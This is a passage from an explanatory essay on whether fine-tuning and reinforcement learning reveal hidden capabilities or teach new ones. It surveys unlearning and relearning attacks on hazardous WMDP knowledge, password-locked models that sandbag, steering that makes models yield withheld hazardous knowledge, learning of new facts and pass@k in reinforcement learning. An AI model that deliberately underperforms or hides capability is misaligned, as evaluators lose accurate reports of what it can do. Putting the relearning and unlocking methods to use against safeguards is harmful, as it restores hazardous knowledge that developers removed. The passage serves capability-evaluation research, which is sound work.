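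*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that unlearning can largely resist retraining, using Deeb and Roger's test. A Llama model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before unlearning. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 28.7%, but retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%. The most resistant combination of methods lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The model lost little general knowledge.

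The test can't establish that this method removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger warn that if unlearning hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. Recovering a fact is good evidence that it was stored, but failing to recover it shows only that this amount and kind of training wasn't enough. The failure is still informative, since an attacker with the same budget wouldn't recover the fact either.

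Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning may be easier to erase than those from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%, little better than guessing. They had originally reported the opposite, but most of the recovery disappeared when they replaced duplicate names in the dataset after a reviewer asked about them.

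### What fine-tuning leaves in place inside the model

The results so far come from scores, but Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already looked inside small models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* to see what happens to an ability when fine-tuning appears to replace it. They found that the old ability usually survived and that fine-tuning added a small amount of processing on top, which they called a wrapper.

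In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* always appeared exactly one more time than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. It seems to have done roughly this. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, it went back to counting *a*.

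They also worked with models that write children's stories. They trained six versions to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again, and did the same with a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists (pretraining data filtering in miniature). Two of the six started from the same level as the control, which makes the comparison easy to read:

| Steps of retraining | Suppressed model 1 | Suppressed model 2 | Control that never saw twists |
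|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The percentages give the share of stories with a twist. The suppressed models got most of the way back while the control was still learning, but by the end the control had caught up. Anyone who looked only at the last row would have no idea which models had known about twists beforehand. (Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably rests on about 16 stories and single entries are noisy. The training loss is firmer evidence, and the control never got its loss as low as the others did.)

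People who cite the wrapper finding tend to leave out its limits. Jain and colleagues studied gentle fine-tuning, which adjusted the weights in steps 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. With the largest adjustments, the old ability sometimes faded, and a model with no shortcut available changed how it did the computation. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

Later work on larger models found something similar for deliberate locks. Le and colleagues studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. As they moved one internal signal towards the value it has when the model answers honestly, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal was nearly there, then recovered. This would explain why steering often fails, since a push that stops short of the threshold has no effect. Setting the signal to its honest value recovered 94% to 101% of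 the accuracy gap, as much as fine-tuning did, without changing any weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise reports that intervening on selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, reveals hidden capability with little effect on honest performance.

Le and colleagues located the signal using grade-school science questions, and it also made the models give hazardous knowledge they had been withholding. This is a very clear case of revealing a capability, since grade-school science contains none of that knowledge and the weights did not change. But the signal differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had led the model to withhold its ability, so a method that recovers ability hidden in one way may not recover ability hidden in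 another.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for unlearning. A model's internal activity varies a great deal from text to text in a few directions and only slightly in most others. The usual unlearning methods mainly change the high-variance directions, which many facts share, so retraining on some facts reverses the change for all of them. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is approximately

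1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Suppose that some amount of retraining reverses 90% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only about 2%. Their more resistant method concentrates its changes in those low-variance directions, so it avoids making the kind of shallow change that Jain and colleagues described.

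### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Fine-tuning installed these locks, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning can remove them, as Greenblatt and colleagues themselves point out. A password lock may be a simple rule in the model's weights, whereas a natural failure to show a capability may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the task well when the password was present, which probably made the good behavior easier to recover. Some of their locks were so easy to remove that further training on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved the scores. Taylor and colleagues give the same caution about their own models.

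Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of the objection by training very small models from scratch so that they never went through an unlocked stage. The models learned a toy task, applying sequences of simple functions to numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. This suggests that unlocking is harder than it appears in the usual experiments, but a toy task can't show how much harder it would be for a large model.

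In the unlearning experiments, Llama 3 had learned the historical dates during ordinary pretraining, with no extra training to keep them easy to recover. Only the hiding was artificial, and fine-tuning still brought the dates back.

Capabilities can also stay hidden without anyone hiding them, at least in toy experiments. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles. For much of training, the models failed when prompted but produced small blue circles when the researchers adjusted their internal representations directly, so the ability had formed before prompts could elicit it. This is some evidence that capabilities can be latent naturally, but the experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning on a few examples would have brought the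 ability out.

No experiment of this kind shows how many examples it would take to elicit a natural latent capability in a large language model. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that it could take many more when good answers are less prominent in the model, and they consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation. A tester who stops after the handful of demonstrations that unlocked a password-locked model could therefore miss a capability that an attacker using more demonstrations would find.

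## How fast does fine-tuning teach facts a model never learned?

In the password-lock and unlearning experiments, researchers tried to recover a capability that the model had once shown. But when a model never learned a fact, fine-tuning has nothing to reveal. If models learn new facts much more slowly than they recover hidden ones, the speed of a gain is a clue to whether the capability was latent or new. Many researchers expected a large difference in speed because they believed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining.

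### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of that belief is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. The workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and Google's Bard's 58%. The model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples also did better than a version of the same Llama model trained on 52,000.

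A thousand examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 300 unrelated questions, so the model must have had most of it already. But people who compare two answers may reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed how much style can matter in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time.

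They also sorted the mistakes of models trained on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 maths problems. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. As they acknowledge, though, the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had, so slow improvement at reasoning doesn't prove that training taught a new skill.

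Safety training seems to fit the hypothesis better than maths does. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a way to separate out the superficial part of what alignment adds. That part was especially large for safety and for avoiding toxic language, which would help explain why refusals are so easy to remove.

The dispute was partly about definitions, since nobody had specified how well a model must perform, or with how little help, for its fine-tuning to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model's weights to reach a chosen score. The hypothesis then becomes that this length is small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute this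 minimum, so they reported the best short programs they found. On grade-school maths, none of their pretrained models scored above 29.6% unaided, but a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% with a 4,358-bit program.

That is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed to solve the problems. But 4,358 bits is about 545 characters of text, enough for about 200 unrelated facts at 20 bits each. A small program can therefore teach the model something new if the model lacks only a short list of facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, none of which depends on a list of missing facts.

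### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first checked which facts the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S knew, so that they could compare new facts with familiar ones. They used tens of thousands of closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. The questions were of twelve types and came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the database Wikidata into questions such as "Where was this person born?" and "Who founded this company?".

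They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same type. For every prompt they recorded the answer the model reached by always choosing the likeliest next word, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of dataset | Example |
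|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Likeliest answer never right, but some random samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

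Whether a fact counts as "unknown" therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets, and some of the unknown facts could be latent. Gekhman and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning the model on other facts and then asking it held-out questions from the unknown category. It never got more than 3.2% of them right. If the model did have more of those facts stored, practice at answering similar questions didn't enable it to recall them.

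*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2-7B only on facts classed as "maybe known", then classified all the facts again. About 31% of the "weakly known" facts had moved up to "maybe known" or "highly known", compared with 3.4% of the "unknown" ones. For Llama 3, the shares were 43% and 8%.

Part of this movement is noise, because the sorting depends on random samples. When Li and colleagues retested the Qwen model without fine-tuning it, about 5% of its weakly known and unknown facts moved up, compared with 11% after fine-tuning. But none of them jumped to "highly known" in the retest, while more than 3,600 did after fine-tuning, which chance can't easily explain. The researchers suggest that the model worked out some answers from related facts in the training data. It may also have already had the answers and become better at recalling them.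 Either way, the "unknown" label looks mostly right, and fine-tuning can reveal many "weakly known" facts even when the training data doesn't state them.

### The learning curves

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of unknown facts. They fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 passes and checked its progress after every pass. No person, place or other item in the training questions or answers appeared in the test, so the model's correct answers there had to come from what it already knew.

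When half the training facts were unknown, the model learned the known half much faster than the unknown half. Its accuracy on separate questions used to monitor training peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. This peak came after 5 to 10 passes through the training data across the different mixtures of known and unknown facts. By the fiftieth pass, the model could answer every question it had trained on, including those about unknown facts, whatever the mixture.

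Learning them had a cost. As the model took in unknown facts, it started giving wrong answers to test questions it would otherwise have got right, which the researchers count as hallucinations. A simple formula fitted the relationship well:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In the half-and-half mixture, once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. When the model has learned the unknown facts too, U is also 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%, about 4.2 points lower. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end of training, though both measured values were higher than the formula's.

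The damage was much greater when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% by the end. Training on facts the model maybe knew did almost no harm and gave the best overall score of any single category. It also raised accuracy on other facts in that category to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Here, fine-tuning clearly made the model better at using knowledge it already had. Practice at the answer format doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the highly known facts provided that practice just as well.

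Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without relying on what it knows. As support, they found that the damage extended, in milder form, to question types absent from training. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the loss of accuracy disappeared. But that training set contained no new facts, so the result fits any explanation in which storing new facts causes the harm.

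### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and looked for the cause. Their main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on held-out facts it also knew well.

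In the first pass or two, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy did not drop and finished at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters followed the same pattern, losing 11 or 12 points. Accuracy on facts that the small model only maybe knew fell further, from about 64% to 43%.

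To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented locations and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names spliced from those of real places, like "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. The model learned every invented fact in both sets, even when there were a million of them. Its score on the held-out facts fell by 39 points after training on a million spliced names, but never by more than 4 points after training on the codes.

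The codes did less harm than the names, which counts against the idea that training on unknown facts simply taught the model to answer without relying on its knowledge. It also counts against the idea that the model ran out of room. Even with 200 countries to choose from, the answers to a million such questions contain less than 8 million bits, or about 0.005 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li put the capacity of language models at about 2 bits per parameter.

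The kinds of new places differed in how similar they looked to real ones. The researchers also tested two intermediate kinds of name, in which random codes replaced part of a spliced name. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for full spliced names. The similarity between the model's internal representations of the new places and of real cities increased in the same order.

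Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which each subject has a key, a pattern of internal activity that the model uses to look up the answer. Similar subjects have similar keys. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also changes the model's answer for Milan, by an amount proportional to

learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the two keys

With many new facts, these small changes add up. If M is the number of new facts and r² is their average squared overlap with an old one, the typical disturbance to the old fact grows with √(M × r²). A hundred times as many facts of the same kind would disturb it ten times as much. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead the right answer had over the next most likely answer. That lead is small for facts the model only maybe knew, which fits their larger losses.

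Kaplan and colleagues say this account can predict which facts will suffer more, but not by how much. Their invented facts also covered only locations and countries. It is less clear that overlapping keys explain the harm Gekhman and co-workers found on unrelated types of question.

The proposed remedy is self-distillation. The researchers save a copy of the model once it has learned the answer format, before it has taken in many new facts. In later training they penalise the model for moving its predictions away from those of the copy. The table compares this with other ways of training the small model on the same mixture:

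| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best result | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation taught the model nearly all the new facts while keeping most of its old knowledge. A developer therefore can't count on an adversary's model losing much of its old knowledge when it learns new facts.

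The last row of the table might help distinguish revealing latent capability from teaching new capability. When training changed only the weights in the attention heads, the model learned the answer format but almost none of the new facts. If a model improved on a test of hazardous capability after the same restricted training, it would be hard to attribute the gain to new facts in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues don't propose this use, and someone would have to check it on larger models and longer answers.

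In a side result from the same study, training only on highly known facts, which should teach the format and nothing else, cut the small model's accuracy on weakly known facts from around 16% to under 5%. The training seems to have made those facts harder for the model to recall. A tester who used only familiar facts to teach a model the format could therefore hide some of the knowledge the test was meant to find.

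Forgetting can also hide some of what fine-tuning taught. For example, a test might have 60 questions about facts a model knows well and 40 about facts it lacks, and the model might start with 56 of the first group right (93%) and none of the second. After training on all 40 missing facts, with results like those of ordinary fine-tuning in the table, it would get about 38 of those 40 right but only 47 of the familiar 60. Its score would rise by only 29, even though it learned 38 facts, because it would get 9 fewer familiar questions right.

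### Teaching from documents instead of questions

Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams presented each new fact in one fixed wording, as a short question with a short answer. In pretraining, by contrast, an important fact usually appears in many texts that word it differently and connect it to other things.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce that variety for a small set of documents, totaling 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4 picked out the people, places and things in them and wrote 455 million tokens of new text about how these were related, about 350 times the original amount. The researchers then continued a model's pretraining on the new text and asked it questions about the documents without letting it see them.

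The training gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have got from having access to the documents while answering. In a hypothetical case where the model scored 40% without the documents and 60% with them, the training would bring it to 56%. Training on repeated rephrasings of the same documents did much worse, and each further batch soon added very little. The gains came from text that related the contents of the documents to each other in new ways.

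GPT-4 may have put some of its own knowledge into the text, so the trained model didn't necessarily learn everything from the original documents. It still learned from the training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which restates the experiment, presents it as a study of data efficiency, meaning how much a model can learn from a small specialised collection. By that standard the method is wasteful, since 350 tokens of training text for each original token is a lot. But the result shows that a model can learn much of what is in a set of documents after its original pretraining has ended. (Anyone who has the documents can also just show them to the model along with the question, which worked better here.)

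These experiments give a rough idea of how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, though none was designed to measure this. In Gekhman's experiment, the model saw each fact once per pass. It had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts after 5 to 10 exposures and all of them after 50. These figures come from one model and one wording, and a model that could repeat the answer after 50 exposures might still have failed a reworded question.

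Although LoRA trains few of a model's weights, it eventually learned about 95% of the new facts in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Full fine-tuning learned about the same share, but faster. Earlier work by Biderman and co-authors, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that LoRA improved a model less on the target subject than full fine-tuning did but did less harm to its other abilities.

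The amount of material probably explains the difference. Donoway and colleagues estimated that LoRA starts to fall behind when the training material contains about 1 bit of information per trained parameter. The answers to 8,000 short questions contain perhaps 100,000 bits, and LoRA usually adds millions of weights to a model of this size. A large body of specialised text could contain far more information, possibly more than LoRA can absorb.

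### Reciting a fact and using it

Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams count a model as having learned an unknown fact when it correctly answers the same question it was trained on. This shows that the model can recite the fact, but not that it would recognise the fact in other words, notice that it is relevant to a problem, or combine it with something else. Most purposes, including harmful ones, would require the model to use the fact in ways like these.

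Raghavendra and colleagues designed a test that separates the two. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data of their Llama 3 model ended, and wrote two questions about each. For example, one question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the other was who that artist's father is. The first question tests recall of the new fact, that the artist is Miley Cyrus. To answer the second, the model must also connect that fact to one it probably learned in pretraining, that her father is Billy Ray Cyrus.

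Before teaching the model any of the news, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on questions that take several steps to answer. This raised its score from 8% to 32% on the direct questions and from 12% to 27% on the two-step questions, although the training data contained nothing from after the cutoff. Perhaps the model could guess some of the answers, or had learned more about later events than its official cutoff date suggests. Whatever the reason, the date of an event doesn't reliably indicate whether a model can answer questions about it. If the researchers had taught the news and the reasoning together, it would have been easy to attribute the 24-point gain on the direct questions to the news.

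Models that had practised multi-step reasoning could reportedly then learn new facts and use them in their answers more effectively than models that had not. So a model can do more with a fact taught by fine-tuning than repeat a memorised reply, but how much more depends on abilities it got elsewhere. A gain on two-step questions can therefore reflect both new and latent capability, because the training supplies only one of the two facts needed.

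The questions in *Synthetic continued pretraining* came from a reading comprehension dataset, so answering them also took more than repeating a trained answer. The varied text probably helped, because a model that reads about the same event from several angles practises recalling it from more starting points than a model trained on a single question. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

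### What "slow" means here

A model fine-tuned on short questions and answers needs more passes over the data to learn new facts than to learn to answer questions about facts it already knows. Fine-tuning can still add knowledge, though people sometimes take this result to mean that it can't. In the same experiments, PaLM 2-S learned every unknown fact that Gekhman's team gave it. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters learned a million invented facts.

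Teaching a model new facts can take many passes over the data, but each pass over a few thousand short questions takes little compute. In Gekhman's longest runs, the model processed 6,142 short questions 50 times each, or about 307,000 in total. If each question and its answer came to 20 tokens, that would be about 6 million tokens, roughly a seventy-fifth of the text that GPT-4 wrote for the continued pretraining experiment. The resources an attacker needs depend much more on where the knowledge comes from and who prepares it than on the number of passes.

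The difference in speed is still useful evidence. If a fine-tuned model improves within the first pass or two through the training data, it has probably learned the format and started using facts it already had, because models in these experiments had barely begun to learn unknown facts by then. A gain that builds up over many passes fits teaching better, provided the test covers facts in the training data. But slow learning doesn't prove that a model was taught something new, since Gemma 3 was also slow to start answering in Greek.

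### Do results on trivia apply to technical procedures?

Researchers choose birthplaces and capitals because these facts are short, easy to check and mostly independent of each other. A laboratory protocol or an engine repair procedure is a long sequence of steps, each with conditions and reasons. None of the experiments described here taught a model one, and there are arguments in both directions about how fast a model would learn it.

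A procedure might be harder to teach than isolated facts because errors accumulate. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, will get the whole sequence right only 36% of the time, although 95% would be an excellent score on a test of separate facts. The model also has to apply the procedure in circumstances that differ from the training text, which is closer to using a fact than to reciting it. If Kaplan and colleagues are right about overlap, new material on a specialised subject should do the most damage to similar knowledge the model already has about that subject, which it often needs to understand the new material. Self-distillation might prevent much of this damage, but Kaplan and colleagues tested it on isolated facts and general instructions.

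A procedure might be easier to teach than unrelated facts, because its steps depend on general principles that a model may have learned from other sources in pretraining. Fine-tuning would then have to supply only the missing parts, whereas a model can't work out where one village is from where another is. Li and colleagues expect something similar for specialised datasets. The facts in these are more closely connected than those in their own trivia questions, so training on some might improve a model's grasp of many others. Deeb and Roger's unlearning test required facts that couldn't be worked out from one another, which would be hard to arrange with the steps of a procedure.

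The method is also hard to apply to procedures. Sorting a fact into one of the four categories required 170 short answers from the model, each compared automatically with the correct one. For a procedure, each attempt is a long text that someone knowledgeable has to grade, and the model may know some steps, partly know others and lack the rest. Gekhman and colleagues say that their categories would need adapting for long answers, and that such answers are difficult to compare with a reference. Experiments that retrain filtered models on hazardous text avoid part of this problem, because the developers chose what to leave out of the pretraining data and so have a better idea of what the model lacks.

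## Does reinforcement learning create new skill or make existing skill reliable?

Fine-tuning on documents or example answers can teach a model the facts they contain. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies only problems and a score for each attempt, so it is less obvious where anything new could come from. The gains can still be large, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case. Most research on the source of these gains uses mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers.

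### Counting rare successes

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model gets a problem right in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If its success rate is 0.01%, the chance is about 2.5%. A model that fails 256 times in a row may therefore still be able to solve the problem occasionally.

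To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@128 for that problem is 1 − (128 × 127)/(256 × 255), or about 75%. This estimate is steadier than one from making only 128 attempts and checking whether any is correct.

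Pass@1, the ordinary score, can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 99% and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 50%, but its pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

### What a reward can amplify

Rare successes matter so much because, in Li and Liu's formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, the reward multiplies p₀, the original model's probability of giving an answer, by exp(R/β). The results are then divided by their total over all answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for a correct answer is about 22,000. That was enough to take a correct answer from once in 1,000 attempts to about 96%, but one that the original model gives once in a billion attempts rises to only 0.002%. The trained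 model gives the right answer half the time if the original model gave it about once in 22,000 attempts.

The smaller β is, the more the reward can pull the trained model away from the original. (Li and Liu call β a temperature in one place and an inverse temperature in another, but the formula is clear.) Halving β to 0.05 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to about 33%.

The formula makes reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is, because it describes an ideal end point. In a real training run, the model has to produce the answer before training can reinforce it. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the answer on each attempt, it has about one chance in 6 million of producing it in 160 attempts. Those odds improve only if practice on other problems makes the answer more likely in the meantime.

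Li and Liu distinguish four regimes by what the original model can practically produce with a given budget:

| Regime | Original model | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces the behaviour stably | Makes it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within an affordable number of attempts | Can make it common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Seldom gets through the chain of unlikely steps leading to it | Needs help from search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
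| Unsupported | Never produces it | Needs new information, because there is nothing to reward |

They count the first two as eliciting a capability. Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for creating a capability, because a behaviour nobody had noticed can suddenly become common. The obvious check is to give the original model many more attempts and see whether the behaviour appears.

### Base models that catch up

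*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and image-based problems and allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

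In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On separate test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The model could probably already solve most of the problems it learned to solve reliably if it had 256 attempts, and after training it could no longer solve some others within that many.

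The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

The pattern has more exceptions than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on the fairly easy MATH500 benchmark, the models trained with each one had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's 96.2%. The highest was 97.4%, a difference of six problems out of 500. That is too small to show that the training created new skill, but it does mean the base model doesn't always score higher.

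*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Across the benchmarks it evaluated, more questions lost all their verified solutions after reinforcement learning than gained a first one.

### Do rare successes count?

A model with enough attempts will sometimes guess right. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models often succeed at large k by guessing, pass@k overstates what they could already do.

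Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that a 32-billion-parameter base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. They proposed counting an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. Another language model checked the reasoning several times per attempt, so the stricter score depends on how well that model spots mistakes.

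Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among 25 grade-school problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. On the hardest AIME24 problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they set aside one ambiguous case. They also removed AIME24 problems that looked guessable, and the curves for the remaining 18 had a similar shape. In programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests, guessing is hardly possible, and the base model still caught up with the trained one. Guessing therefore inflates pass@k for mathematics, but it doesn't explain the main result.

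A skill that takes hundreds of attempts is no use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run the tests on 256 programs and keep the one that passes, but someone with 256 versions of a laboratory procedure can't try them all. For that person, a rise in pass@1 from 10% to 28% makes the model more useful, even if every answer was latent.

Reinforcement learning in effect moves the checking of answers from use to training. The trainer needs a way to score the model's attempts, but people who download the trained model don't. The transfer is far from complete, though. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 for all six algorithms. A base model's pass@256 therefore gives some idea of how much there is to bring out, but it poorly predicts how reliable the model will be after this kind of training.

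### Evidence of gains beyond the base model

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known paper to claim that reinforcement learning can create new skill as well as make existing skill reliable. It argues that earlier training runs were too short and covered too narrow a range of tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the method as training for more steps on more varied tasks, while periodically resetting the reference model from which the penalty β measures drift.

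The resets could matter a great deal because, in Li and Liu's formula, each one replaces p₀ with the model as trained so far, so the boosts multiply. With β at 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer rises to 0.002% in the first round and to about 33% in the second. Limiting how far the model can move in each round therefore doesn't limit how far it can move in total, provided the model produces the answer at some point during training.

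The gains from longer training do seem to level off. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL reached a plateau at about 3,000 steps. Further training of the same kind moved the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then to 62.02. Training with many more attempts at each problem raised it to 62.85, which fits the idea that a reward works only on answers the model happens to produce. However, average scores can't show whether the model began to solve problems it could never solve before.

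*What Broke & Why* reports that the team cancelled a longer training run because a short one had not enabled the model to solve any new problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Cancelling may have been a sensible way to save money, but 30 problems and a short run are weak evidence of what a longer run would have done.

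*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for new skill from that year. They argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls, because ordinary reinforcement learning mostly trains on problems that already count as solved. In their runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem at a time. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and a model with that rate is virtually certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

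Their figures support the claim about wasted effort. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Chance explains part of the change in both directions. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts.

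The more persuasive experiment trained only on problems where all eight of the model's current attempts had failed. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's level on hard benchmarks. But the training had no correct solutions to reinforce, so it could only make the wrong ones less likely. That presumably made solutions the model had rarely tried more likely. If so, this was still reweighting, although the model could now solve some problems within 256 attempts that the base model could not.

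They built a full training method on this idea. The table compares its pass@256 with that of the base model and of one of the ordinary methods:

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
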